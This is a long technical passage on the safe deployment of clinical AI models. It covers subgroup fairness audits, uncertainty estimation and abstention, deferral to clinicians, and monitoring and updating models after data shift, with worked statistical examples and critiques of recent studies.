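A subgroup audit, such as the one Dutta and colleagues included in their sepsis validation, compares a model's performance between groups of patients, but its estimates are imprecise for small groups. If a group includes only 20 patients with the disease and the model catches 12, its true sensitivity could plausibly range from about 40% to 80%. Estimating sensitivity to within ten percentage points takes 100 cases. At the sepsis rate in the Tufts hospitals, collecting that many from a group that makes up 2% of patients would take about 150,000 encounters. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues left out groups with 15 or fewer patients. In one of their collections, patients over 80 had the highest rate of underdiagnosis of any age group, but this result was based on only 37 images.

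Combining small groups makes the estimate more precise but can hide differences between them. In the data that Yang and colleagues used, the racial category "other" covered 20% of the Boston images and 28% of the Californian ones. But when patients are divided into many groups, some gaps will appear by chance. If a model were perfectly fair and researchers made 1,386 independent comparisons without correcting for multiple testing, about 69 would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

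Missing demographic data can make an audit impossible. Only two of the six X-ray collections recorded race, so Yang and colleagues could test whether racial fairness carried over between Boston and California, but not in Spain or Vietnam. When an analysis needed demographic values, they also excluded patients who lacked them. If a hospital did the same and its staff recorded race less often for patients who arrived unconscious or spoke another language, its audit would leave out people for whom the model might work worst.

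Auditors also need to know which patients were actually ill. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* points out that expert labels are expensive and that a hospital adopting an imaging model usually has none for its own patients. Existing labels can mislead if clinicians missed the same diseases as the model. Obermeyer and colleagues could show that the care management scores were biased because they had diagnoses and laboratory results to compare with the costs.

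## Recognising cases the model should not decide

A subgroup audit can show that a model misses disease more often in some patients, but not whether it is wrong about a particular patient. For that, the software needs a measure of uncertainty for each case. It can then abstain, which means withholding its output and passing the case to a person or a fallback procedure. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that the software always provides an answer, whether or not there are good grounds for one.

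### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and training the model on more patients like the one in question would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty, the source of the Bayes error, remains no matter how many such patients the developers add. Only a new kind of information, such as another test, can reduce it.

A predicted risk alone does not show how uncertain the estimate is. Suppose a model gives two patients a risk of 30%. The training data included 2,000 patients like the first, 600 of whom had the outcome, so the true risk is probably between 28% and 32%. It included only ten like the second, three of whom had the outcome, so the true risk could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

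A model can return a very high probability even for an impossible input. Suppose a simple model doubles the odds of sepsis for each degree of temperature above 37 °C. If a nurse types 73 instead of 37, the model multiplies the odds by about 69 billion and returns a risk of practically 100%, although it has never processed a patient with such a temperature. Sarah Verboom, a breast screening researcher at Radboud University Medical Center, notes in RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) that neural networks also tend to be overconfident, so the predicted probability of cancer is not always a good guide to certainty.

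### Ensembles

An ensemble estimates epistemic uncertainty by comparing several models. Developers might train five networks from different random starting points, or train each on a different random sample of the records. Every new patient then gets five predicted risks. For a yes-or-no outcome, the two kinds of uncertainty add up:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the risk from model i and p̄ is the average of the five. The left side is the total uncertainty, the first term on the right estimates the aleatoric part, and the variance estimates the epistemic part. If the models predict 48%, 49%, 50%, 51% and 52% for one patient, the average is 50% and their disagreement accounts for less than 0.1% of the total uncertainty. If they predict 5%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 95% for a second patient, the average is still 50%, but disagreement accounts for 58%. More training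 data would probably help with the second patient but hardly at all with the first.

Sáez and colleagues also describe a method that needs less computation, which makes small, realistic changes to one patient's inputs and measures how much the prediction changes. Both methods can miss errors that come from the training data as a whole. If five networks learn the same scanner mark as a shortcut for fractures, their predictions will agree but all be wrong when the scanner changes.

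### Out-of-distribution detection

Out-of-distribution detection checks whether a patient resembles the training patients. In a common version, developers represent each training patient as a list of numbers, often taken from the network's internal features. The software measures the distance from a new patient to the nearest training patients and flags the new patient if that distance exceeds a cut-off. Developers might set the cut-off so that the software flags 5% of ordinary patients.

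Other versions use the prediction itself. *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* left one of five breast cancer subtypes out of the training data, then measured the entropy of the model's predictions, which is high when the model spreads its probability over several answers. Average entropy was 0.271 for the omitted subtype and 0.133 for the others, but these averages don't show how many tumors of the omitted subtype an entropy cut-off would catch.

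Most flags will also be false, as with any alert for something rare. If five in 1,000 patients are of a new kind, a detector that finds four of them and flags 5% of the others will raise about 54 flags, of which only four are correct. The method also fails when a patient's entries look ordinary and the decisive fact is missing, as in the dispatch case.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a list of possible diagnoses that has a known error rate. It works with any model, but it needs a calibration set of patients whose diagnoses are known and whom the developers did not use for training. The procedure has four steps:

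1. Choose an error target α, such as 10%.
2. For each of the n calibration patients, calculate a score that is high when the model did badly, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the true diagnosis.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off.
4. For a new patient, calculate the same score for every possible diagnosis and list those that do not exceed the cut-off.

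With 99 calibration patients and a 10% target, the position is 100 × 0.9, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.85. The list then includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. If a breathless patient has probabilities of 55% for pneumonia, 30% for heart failure, 10% for chronic lung disease and 5% for a pulmonary embolism, the list contains pneumonia and heart failure. If a patient has a 93% probability of pneumonia, the list contains only pneumonia.

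The method guarantees that

P(true diagnosis is on the list) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 99 calibration patients and the new patient is equally probable. The new patient's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the lists are then longer.

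The guarantee holds only on average, over all patients and all possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration patients, a hospital's actual coverage will typically be within about three percentage points of 90%. Coverage can also differ between groups. If the list contains the true diagnosis for 95% of 800 easy cases and 70% of 200 hard ones, overall coverage is still 90%.

The guarantee also does not apply separately to patients with only one diagnosis on their list. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients get a single diagnosis, which is wrong for 80 of them, and the longer lists omit the true diagnosis for 20 of the other 500. Overall coverage is 90%, but 16% of the single diagnoses are wrong. A hospital that lets software decide only these apparently clear cases has to measure their error rate separately.

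### What weighting can repair

Data shift breaks exchangeability because the new patients come from a different source than the calibration patients. Suppose the hospital with 20% hard cases takes over a clinic, and the share of hard cases rises to 60%. Coverage falls to 80% (0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70%). The software now omits the true diagnosis twice as often, and clinicians cannot detect this from its lists.

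If the shift is a pure covariate shift, the hospital can restore the guarantee by weighting each calibration patient by how common such patients are now, divided by how common they were before. Easy cases get a weight of 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, and hard cases get 0.6/0.2, or 3. The new cut-off is the smallest score for which calibration patients scoring at or below it make up at least 90% of the total weight, including the new patient's own weight. Estimating the weights requires only the features of old and new patients, so the hospital doesn't have to wait for diagnoses. But the estimates have to be right, and because the weights are uneven, the 99 patients in this example provide only about as much information as 50 equally weighted ones.

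A similar correction works for a pure prevalence shift if the hospital knows how common each diagnosis has become. Weighting can't help with a kind of patient who is absent from the calibration set. It also can't correct for a concept shift, because the old diagnoses no longer show how features and outcomes are related. The hospital then needs recently diagnosed patients for calibration, and until it has them, the 90% is not guaranteed.

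### The trade-off between error and coverage

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a paper on checking scientific claims, describes abstention with two functions, one that makes the prediction and one that determines whether to use it. Coverage is the share of cases the model decides, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases. If it refers the 200 most uncertain cases to a clinician and these contain 60 of the errors, 40 errors remain in the 800 cases it decides. Its error rate falls from 10% to 5%, and its coverage, the share of cases it decides, is 80%. Referring 200 cases at random would remove about 20 errors and leave the rate at about 10%.

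Confidence scores can help identify cases the model should not decide even if they are poorly calibrated, as long as the likely errors get the lowest scores. In the breast cancer study with the omitted subtype, the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy averaged about 17 percentage points. Keeping only the half of cases with the highest confidence scores still raised accuracy from 79% to 94%.

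The model was wrong on 30% of the 200 cases passed to clinicians, who may find many of them difficult too. If clinicians get 10% of them wrong, the whole service makes 60 errors instead of 100. If they get 30% wrong, it makes 100 errors, as many as the model would have made alone. A clinician's usual error rate is a poor guide to their error rate on these cases, because it comes from a mixture of easy and hard cases. Leaving 80% of cases to the model also saves less than 80% of the work. If each of the 200 cases takes three times as long as an ordinary case, clinicians keep 43% of the original work rather than 20%.

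Abstention may also leave clinicians with most of the sick patients. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, a model classified images of the digestive tract after a shift in resolution. Its accuracy rose from 68% to 85% when it kept only the quarter of images it was most confident about. In that quarter, its specificity was 98.5%, but its sensitivity was only 61%. The model was mainly good at recognizing normal images, and the experts would have had to find most of the abnormalities in the other three-quarters.

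Checking for empty outputs can sometimes identify many of the cases a model should not decide. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* tested models that outline liver tumors on scans. For one model, passing on the least confident 30% of cases reduced complete failures from 28.8% to 7.2%. In 22 of the 35 cases passed on, however, the model had outlined nothing. Until about 20% of cases had been passed on, the confidence score did no better than a rule that removed these empty outputs.

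### Clinical tests of deferral

CoDoC, an early system from Google and DeepMind, compares the model with the clinician instead of relying on the model's uncertainty alone. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues trained it on past cases with a known diagnosis, the AI's score and the clinician's opinion (*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, 2022 preprint; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023). For each score, CoDoC estimates whether the AI or the clinician is more likely to be right, and it defers to the clinician when the clinician is.

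The researchers tested CoDoC on stored mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had cancer. Using CoDoC to select which cases to defer to the usual double reading by radiologists would have found as many cancers as double reading alone, while recalling 41 instead of 48 women per 1,000 for further tests. It would also have cut the average number of readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7.

In a second test, the team used chest X-rays from 23,954 people screened for tuberculosis in Bangladesh. CoDoC improved the specificity of three commercial products by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points, but it did not improve the other two, which were far better than the radiologists. Even a flexible rule fitted directly to the test data produced almost no improvement. Deferral helps only if the person tends to be right where the model is wrong. In *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error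 Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, Damar and Yaman (2026) found some potential for this, as a commercial system and a physician made partly different errors on chest X-rays from 920 emergency patients, but they compared the system with only one physician.

Verboom's team used 41,469 Dutch screening exams to test a rule based on the model's uncertainty. They set the thresholds on half of the exams and evaluated the rule on the other half. The AI decided the 38% of exams for which its predictions were certain, and two radiologists read the rest.

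| | Double reading | AI with deferral |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 exams | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 exams | 23.9 | 23.6 |

The model's AUROC was 0.96 on exams where it was certain and 0.87 on those where it was uncertain. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to have an uncertain score, but they would have received the ordinary double reading, so abstention would not have left them worse off. The AI alone would have made 19% of the decisions to recall a woman, and RSNA reports that most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram.

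*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested a system that can let the AI decide, defer to a radiologist, or defer and show the radiologist the AI's output. The study used 324 chest X-rays with radiologists' readings made with and without AI, and pooled the readings as if one radiologist had made them all. The AI alone was correct on 92.0% of findings, and deferral without the third option did no better. With that option, accuracy reached 97.5% and the system deferred 38% of cases. A version that received only the name of the condition, without the image or the AI's score, also reached 97.5%. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from learning which option is best for each condition, and little from recognising difficult images.

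All these tests reuse stored readings, so they assume that clinicians would treat a deferred case exactly as they would if no AI existed. In other simulations, the clinicians' behavior is entirely invented. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* simulated clinicians who always accepted the AI's prediction for certain patients, such as elderly ones, and accepted it one time in five for everyone else.

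*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician treated nine written cases of acute respiratory failure based on real patients. The first three came without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see either all the AI's predictions or the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that were mostly wrong. The table covers only the predictions hidden from the second group, about 11% of which were correct.

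| | No AI | AI predictions shown | AI abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Abstention removed the excess of unneeded treatment but not the excess of missed treatment. Clinicians may have taken the abstention message to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that they understood it. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites this trial as evidence that deferral moves error instead of removing it. This slightly overstates the result, since clinicians made fewer errors when the model abstained than when they saw its wrong predictions. But they did no better than clinicians without AI, even though the researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, which no real system could do.

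The result may not apply to breast screening. The clinicians in the trial saw predictions for some conditions and not for others, which may have drawn their attention to the conditions shown. A radiologist who receives a deferred mammogram would see no AI output at all. Only a trial in a working screening program could show whether the simulated savings occur in practice.

### Asking for missing information

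A missing input matters if its value could change the decision. The software can check this by trying the plausible values. Suppose a sepsis alert triggers at a predicted risk of 20% and a patient has no lactate result. If the predicted risk is 6% with a normal lactate and 35% with a high one, the software should request the test. If the risk ranges from 40% to 70% depending on the result, it should trigger the alert at once, because waiting for the laboratory would only delay treatment.

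When the answer matters but nobody can get it in time, the software should warn the clinician and show the range of 6% to 35%. Filling the gap with a typical value and reporting a single figure would hide this uncertainty. Sáez and colleagues accept automatic corrections of missing or implausible inputs, but only if the software notifies the user and calculates how much the correction affects the result.

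When an essential input is missing, a simpler rule may be safer than the model. For example, version 2 of Epic's sepsis model is unreliable in the first hour without a blood count, so a hospital could use a bedside score based on breathing, pulse and blood pressure until the count arrives. The hospital would also need to validate that score on its own patients.

### Whether language models notice gaps

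Language models can ask for missing information in ordinary words, but they may differ in when they do so. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) tested three recent models on 50 synthetic cases, revealing 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of the evidence. At each stage, the model could give a diagnosis, ask for one more item or defer to a clinician. At least two models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. With all the evidence revealed, Qwen 3.8 27B still asked for more in half the cases, compared with 6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

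The researchers then checked whether Qwen asked useful questions by comparing the item it chose with one picked at random.

| After one more item | Qwen's choice | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a diagnosis | 68% | 57% |
| Gave the correct diagnosis | 44% | 38% |
| Share of diagnoses that were correct | 65% | 67% |

Qwen's own questions may have made it more likely to give a diagnosis, but they did not clearly make it more accurate. Neither of the first two differences was firmly established. With the extra options, Qwen avoided 14 of the 32 wrong diagnoses made by a version that could only decide or abstain, but it also lost 43 of that version's 105 correct ones. The cases were synthetic and nobody had established the right action for each of them, so the test can't show which model behaved best.

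Other tests suggest that many models answer when they should not. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, removed key details from medical exam questions and measured the models' uncertainty using conformal prediction with a 10% error target. Uncertainty rose much less when patient details were removed than when an explicit option to abstain was added to the list of answers, and larger models were not consistently better. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, replaced the correct answer in such questions with "I abstain", which the models rarely chose.

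In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians and language models graded answers to clinical questions and could abstain if they were unsure. Physicians abstained more often as the questions became harder, but the two models whose grades were closest to the physicians' never abstained.

A hospital also can't rely on a language model's stated confidence. Maximin Lange and colleagues at King's College London and MIT found that a model could give the same numerical confidence for a patient from an unfamiliar setting as for a textbook case (reported in Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) found that the reliability of uncertainty estimates, including their calibration, varied with medical specialty and question type. A model whose stated confidence is accurate in cardiology may therefore be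 overconfident in dermatology, so a hospital would have to check each use separately.

### Fallback, outages and ignored warnings

Handing over a case is safe only if the person or system that receives it can handle it. *MultiRetNet*, a paper on diabetic eye disease, proposes sending low-confidence cases to a more senior reviewer but did not test this. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) considers falling back on a default automated system instead. A default system is quicker and needs no staff, but it protects patients only if it works on the cases that were difficult for the first model.

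Data shift can leave clinicians with more cases than they can review. A department may have enough radiologists to review the 200 cases in every 1,000 that a model usually refers to them as uncertain. If a new scanner makes the model uncertain about 800, it is right to abstain, but the radiologists then have four times as many cases to review. An epidemic could have the same effect while staff are ill. A hospital therefore needs a limit on referrals, above which it stops using the model and uses another method to decide which patients to see first.

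The main danger in an outage is that nobody notices it. A ward screen without sepsis alerts may mean that no patient is at risk, or that the data feed has stopped. The software should show when it last received data, delete scores that are too old and display "no score" differently from a low score. Nurses can then calculate a simple early warning score by hand, if they have practiced it recently and know who can authorise the switch to manual scoring. When the feed returns, the software should first rescore the patients who were on the ward during the gap, since some may have crossed the alert threshold unnoticed.

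Clinicians may start to ignore all these warnings. In the earlier example, the model would have been right in 140 of the 200 uncertain cases, so a clinician who dismissed every warning and followed the model would usually be correct. Issuing fewer warnings would help, as would sending uncertain cases straight to a reader, so that there is no warning to dismiss.

Frequent flags can still be useful. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a live AI system flagged 1,345 mammograms, 12.4% of the total, for additional human review. The readers dismissed 96% of the flags, most of them quickly, but recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers. In a simulation, a higher threshold would have produced 896 flags and found 10 of the 11 cancers.

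## Monitoring and updating a model in use

To learn whether a model has become less accurate for patients in general, a hospital has to compare many predictions with what happened afterward, because a warning about an uncertain case concerns only one patient. Fernández-Narro and colleagues describe "silent failures", in which a model keeps producing predictions and gives no warning that the conditions it depends on have changed.

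### The monitoring loop

For monitoring, the software should log the inputs, score, time and model version for every prediction, along with whether an alert appeared and what staff did next. Analysts compare recent inputs and scores with those from a reference period, usually the months of local validation. Once patients' outcomes are known, they compare them with the predictions. If something has changed, they have to find the cause before anyone acts, because a broken data feed and a new virus need different responses. A record of the resulting decision lets later staff see why a threshold or model version changed.

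Outcomes can arrive long after predictions. Nobody can score a prediction of death within two weeks until the two weeks are over. Hospitals often enter diagnosis codes only after discharge, and a cancer missed at screening may take years to appear. For scans, somebody has to label new images at regular intervals, and *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives this as the reason that tracking a model's accuracy is hard in practice.

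Alerts also distort the outcomes used to check the model, because a correct alert looks false when treatment prevents sepsis. Patients who scored below the threshold provide a partial check, since no alert changed their care. If more of them develop sepsis than the model predicted, it is probably underestimating their risk. But their outcomes can't show whether high scores are still correct.

### Comparing inputs with a reference period

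Inputs are available at once, so analysts can check them while they wait for outcomes. The population stability index (PSI) measures how much the distribution of an input or a score has changed. Analysts divide its values into bins and compare the share of patients in each:

PSI = sum over bins of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

No term can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. Suppose a hospital tracks patients' ages.

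| Age | Old share | New share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 50% | 35% | 0.054 |
| 50 to 69 | 30% | 35% | 0.008 |
| 70 or over | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |

The index is about 0.10, just over a common cut-off for investigating, but the change may be harmless. Suppose a sepsis model correctly assigns the three age groups risks of 2%, 6% and 15%. Among 1,000 patients, it predicts 58 cases before the change and 73 after it, and both figures match the number of cases that occur. The total rises because more of the patients are older, while the predicted risk for each age group remains correct.

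Now suppose the ages stay the same, but a drug-resistant infection raises the true risk for patients under 50 from 2% to 6%. The index for age is zero. The model still predicts 58 cases, but 78 occur. With an alert threshold of 10%, it misses 30 cases among the under-50s instead of 10. Comparing inputs cannot detect such a concept shift if the inputs have not changed.

The index also rises by chance in small samples, so a cut-off is of little use without a minimum sample size. With ten equal bins and 100 new patients a week, the index averages about 0.09 when nothing has changed, and exceeds 0.1 in about one week in three. A hospital that tracked 20 such inputs would get about seven false warnings a week. With 1,000 patients a week, the average falls to about 0.009.

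### Counting outcomes with a CUSUM chart

Once outcomes arrive, a CUSUM (cumulative sum) control chart can detect a small, persistent error that no single month would reveal. The expected number of cases in a month is the sum of all the predicted risks. Each month, analysts update a running total S:

new S = the larger of 0 and (old S + observed cases − expected cases − k)

The allowance k absorbs ordinary variation, and the chart signals when S exceeds a limit h. Suppose the model predicts 20 cases every month, k is 2 and h is 10.

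| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed cases | 21 | 19 | 24 | 25 | 23 | 26 | 24 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 12 |

The chart signals in month 7. Even the worst month, with 26 cases, was well within the range expected by chance. With these settings, the chart would give a false alarm every three to four years on average if variation were purely random, and take about four months to detect a rise from 20 to 25 cases. Raising h makes false alarms rarer but delays detection.

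This chart detects predicted risks that are too low. A second chart, with observed and expected cases swapped, detects risks that are too high. Treatment affects both charts. If cases would have risen to 25, but treatment prompted by alerts prevented five, the hospital would record 20 and the first chart would stay flat.

Charting observed against expected cases can reveal inaccurate risk predictions even when the AUROC stays steady. *Beyond P-Values* (Chakraborty, 2026) simulated a model over 12 months as the outcome's prevalence gradually changed. The AUROC stayed near 0.83, but the average gap between predicted and true risk grew from 2 to 12 percentage points. Chakraborty calls this a toy example, and it doesn't show how often this happens in hospitals.

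### The triggers proposed in STRAICS

A hospital also has to decide how large a change should prompt action. Al-Horani and Tadesse propose numerical triggers for this as part of their STRAICS framework.

| Measure | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| PSI | Above 0.1 | Investigate |
| PSI | Above 0.2 | Retrain |
| AUROC | Down by more than 5% | Review |
| Calibration slope | Off by more than 20% | Review |
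| Brier score | Up by more than 15% | Review |

The calibration slope is 1 when predicted risks are spread out by the right amount, and below 1 when they are too extreme. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 or 0), so a lower score is better. Al-Horani and Tadesse recommend retraining the model every 6 to 12 months on at least 5,000 patient encounters.

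Al-Horani and Tadesse base the triggers on statistical process control and state that they fit US regulatory principles and an international report on trustworthy AI. This supports fixing triggers in advance, but it doesn't show that a population stability index (PSI) of 0.2 is a better cut-off than 0.15 or 0.3, or that patients do better when a hospital retrains at that point. Al-Horani and Tadesse tell hospitals to adjust the thresholds to their own patients and tolerance for risk. Their instructions are also not entirely consistent, because they call for retraining when the PSI exceeds 0.2, but their decision table lists only continued monitoring, recalibration or a return to an earlier version.

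A model can be badly wrong without setting off any of the five triggers. Suppose the heart attack drug described earlier halves every patient's odds of a heart attack and the model has no data on who takes it. The inputs don't change, so the PSI is zero. The AUROC barely changes, and the calibration slope stays at 1 because all the predicted odds are too high by the same factor. The Brier score improves, because most patients had a low risk and fewer of them now have a heart attack. Only a comparison of observed and expected cases would reveal the problem, so a hospital that adopts these triggers should add that comparison.

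Small hospitals face the opposite problem, because chance variation can set off a trigger. A 5% drop from an AUROC of 0.80 is only 0.04, which is less than the margin of error of around 0.05 with about 50 cases. If 3% of patients have sepsis, even 5,000 encounters contain only about 150 cases, fewer than the 200 that Alkan and colleagues cite as the minimum for checking calibration.

### Testing detection and repair in Toronto

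The most detailed recent experiment on hospital records is a Toronto study, *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025). It used the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards in seven hospitals between 2010 and 2020. A neural network made a daily estimate of each patient's risk of dying within two weeks. To detect data shift without waiting to learn which patients died, the researchers ran the records of earlier and later groups of patients through the network and tested whether the two sets of predicted risks could have come from the same distribution.

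The method detected one shift when a hospital changed how many BNP tests (for heart failure) it ran, and another when the number of D-dimer tests (for blood clots) changed. These shifts worsened the model's performance for some groups of patients. The AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease, and the change in BNP testing lowered it by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system.

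The method detected no shift when two hospitals replaced their troponin test with a high-sensitivity version. That result may be correct for a model that predicts death rather than heart attacks. The method also found no shift between the whole pandemic period and earlier years, but 14-day windows revealed one in April 2020, during the first lockdown. A long window can hide a brief shift. Because the predicted risks depend only on the inputs, the method, like the PSI, cannot detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

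Subasri and colleagues then simulated updating the model from March 2019 to August 2020. Updates triggered by a detected shift worked better than updates at fixed intervals. The best version updated every 120 days, used the previous 60 days of data to allow for late outcomes, and tested for shift on 1,000 encounters. They warn that other hospitals would have to find their own settings.

They report that updating raised the AUROC by 0.44 over a locked model during the pandemic. This figure is hard to accept because the AUROCs they report for different patient groups lie between 0.75 and 0.87, so a gain of 0.44 would mean that the locked model performed worse than chance. The finding that updating helped is more credible than the size of the reported gain, but it still needs confirmation in a hospital that updates a live model.

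### ReclAIm and medical images

Researchers have also begun to use language models to automate both monitoring and updating. *ReclAIm* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2025) describes a prototype in which a master agent built on GPT-4.1 directs three others that train, compare and fine-tune image models (fine-tuning means further training on new data). A user can ask in ordinary language whether a model's performance has declined. The system compares performance on new images with that on the original test images, and fine-tunes the model if any measure has dropped by more than 5%.

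Tzanis and Klontzas tested this on 18 models and five public collections of MRI scans, CT scans and chest X-rays. Eight models crossed the 5% threshold. One model for detecting COVID-19 on CT scans went from correctly identifying 92% of one class to 17.5%, and fine-tuning brought it back to within 2% of the original figure. Another, for detecting an enlarged heart, dropped by 41% on the same measure and also recovered. Fine-tuning improved a third model only slightly.

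These results show that the agents can carry out the steps, but they are weak evidence about data shift. Only the heart X-rays were split by date. For the other four collections, the "new" images were a random part of the same data, so any decline came from chance or an unstable model rather than a change at a hospital. The 5% rule makes such false alarms likely. If a model finds 80% of tumors and each test includes 80 patients with tumors, the share it finds will drop by at least four percentage points (5% of 80%) by chance about one time in four. ReclAIm also needs correct labels for the new images, and the researchers did not test whether fine-tuning made the models worse at anything they had learned before.

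### Choosing a response

When a decline is real, retraining is only one of several options.

| Response | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Change the alert threshold | The ranking is sound but there are too many or too few alerts | Displayed risks stay wrong |
| Recalibrate | The ranking is sound but the risks are wrong | Needs recent outcomes |
| Retrain | The ranking itself has become worse | Needs many outcomes and a new validation |
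| Roll back to an earlier version | An update caused the decline | Doesn't help if the patients have changed |
| Switch off | The model may be doing harm and no quick repair exists | Patients lose any benefit |

Recalibration usually adjusts the logarithm of the odds:

ln(new odds) = a + b × ln(old odds)

Analysts estimate a and b from recent patients. In the heart attack example, b is 1 and a is −ln 2, or −0.69, which halves everyone's odds and turns a predicted risk of 30% into about 18%. Because recalibration estimates only two numbers, it needs far fewer outcomes than retraining, which may adjust millions. It is a sensible first repair when the model still ranks patients correctly by risk. It can do harm if the model's alerts prevented some of the outcomes, because it would then lower the predicted risks of the patients the model had helped.

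A hospital may be able to suspend a model only for the patients it appears to harm. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes a trial design in which researchers stop using a sepsis model in one patient group if they see signs of harm there. That group returns to standard care while developers retrain the model on the group's data, and clinicians keep using the model in the other groups. Patients in those groups keep any benefit from the model, but the design works only if the harmed group is large enough for researchers to detect the harm.

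### Catastrophic forgetting

A neural network stores what it has learned about all diseases in the same set of internal numbers, which retraining adjusts to reduce errors on the new data. This can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the network loses abilities it learned earlier. If the new data contain no cases of a rare tumor, for example, the network can lose its ability to recognize that tumor without making more errors on the new data, so nothing in the training process prevents the loss.

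Developers can reduce the risk of forgetting by mixing old cases into the new data, or by penalizing large changes to the model's weights, as ReclAIm does. They can also freeze most of the network and retrain only its last layer. Shorter training periods help too, since Subasri and colleagues found that longer ones led to forgetting. In a separate experiment, they adapted a model to community hospitals and found that it performed worse in academic hospitals as they added more community data. An update that helps the hospital that supplied the data can therefore make the model worse for other hospitals that use it.

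Average accuracy across a typical mix of patients will rarely reveal that a model has become worse at recognising a rare disease after an update. If one patient in 1,000 has the disease, a test set of 4,000 contains about four such patients, and missing all of them would lower overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. To detect such losses, a hospital needs a separate collection of rare-disease cases and has to test every update on it.

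### AEGIS

Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, propose rules for deciding whether to release an update. They divide the data into three parts. Developers train the model on one set, which grows over time, and test every new version on a fixed "golden" set that they never use for training. They use each new batch of patients to test for data shift, then add it to the training set.

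The software issues one of four decisions about a new version:

- **Reject** if performance on the golden set is below a safety floor.
- **Clinical review** if performance is just above the floor, or clearly below that of the original model.
- **Conditional approval** if performance is adequate but the new batch shows a minor data shift, or another measure such as fairness causes concern.
- **Approve** if the new version passes every check.

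A separate alarm goes off if the version already in use performs poorly on the new batch or if the data shift is severe. Checking that version separately from the proposed update matters most when both fail, because the hospital then has no safe update to install and can't trust the model it is running.

Afdideh and colleagues first tested AEGIS with a sepsis model and intensive care records from 20,336 patients. The first six assessments used data from one hospital, and the software approved them all. For the next five, the researchers created conditions meant to produce particular decisions.

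| Condition | Sensitivity | AUROC | Decision | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch from another hospital | 81% | 0.92 | Conditional approval | No |
| Training data contaminated with the other hospital's | 70.2% | 0.92 | Clinical review | No |
| 100 patients with extreme values | 69.7% | 0.92 | Approve | Yes |
| Clean batch | 82% | 0.92 | Approve | No |
| Corrupted labels and inputs | 43% | 0.91 | Reject | Yes |

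In the last case, sensitivity fell sharply while the AUROC hardly changed, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have accepted the update. In the third case, oddly, the software approved a version with slightly lower sensitivity than the one it had just sent for clinical review. Afdideh and colleagues explain that without the alarm, their rules would have sent this version for review too, and argue that a risk to the model in use strengthens the case for replacing it. That urgency may justify reviewing the new version faster, but it is a weak reason to skip the review.

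Engineered cases show that the rules work as written, but the researchers say these cases don't show how well AEGIS detects unplanned shifts. To test that, they drew batches of patients from two real hospitals and checked whether a score based on 34 inputs could tell the hospitals apart. With 100 patients per batch, the score ranked every batch from the second hospital above every batch from the first, but never reached the preset cut-off. It reached the cut-off in 11% of batches of 200 and in all batches of 500, with no false alarms. An intensive care unit that admits ten patients a week would need almost a year to collect 500. The score covers only covariate shift, although a concept shift could still show up as a fall in performance.

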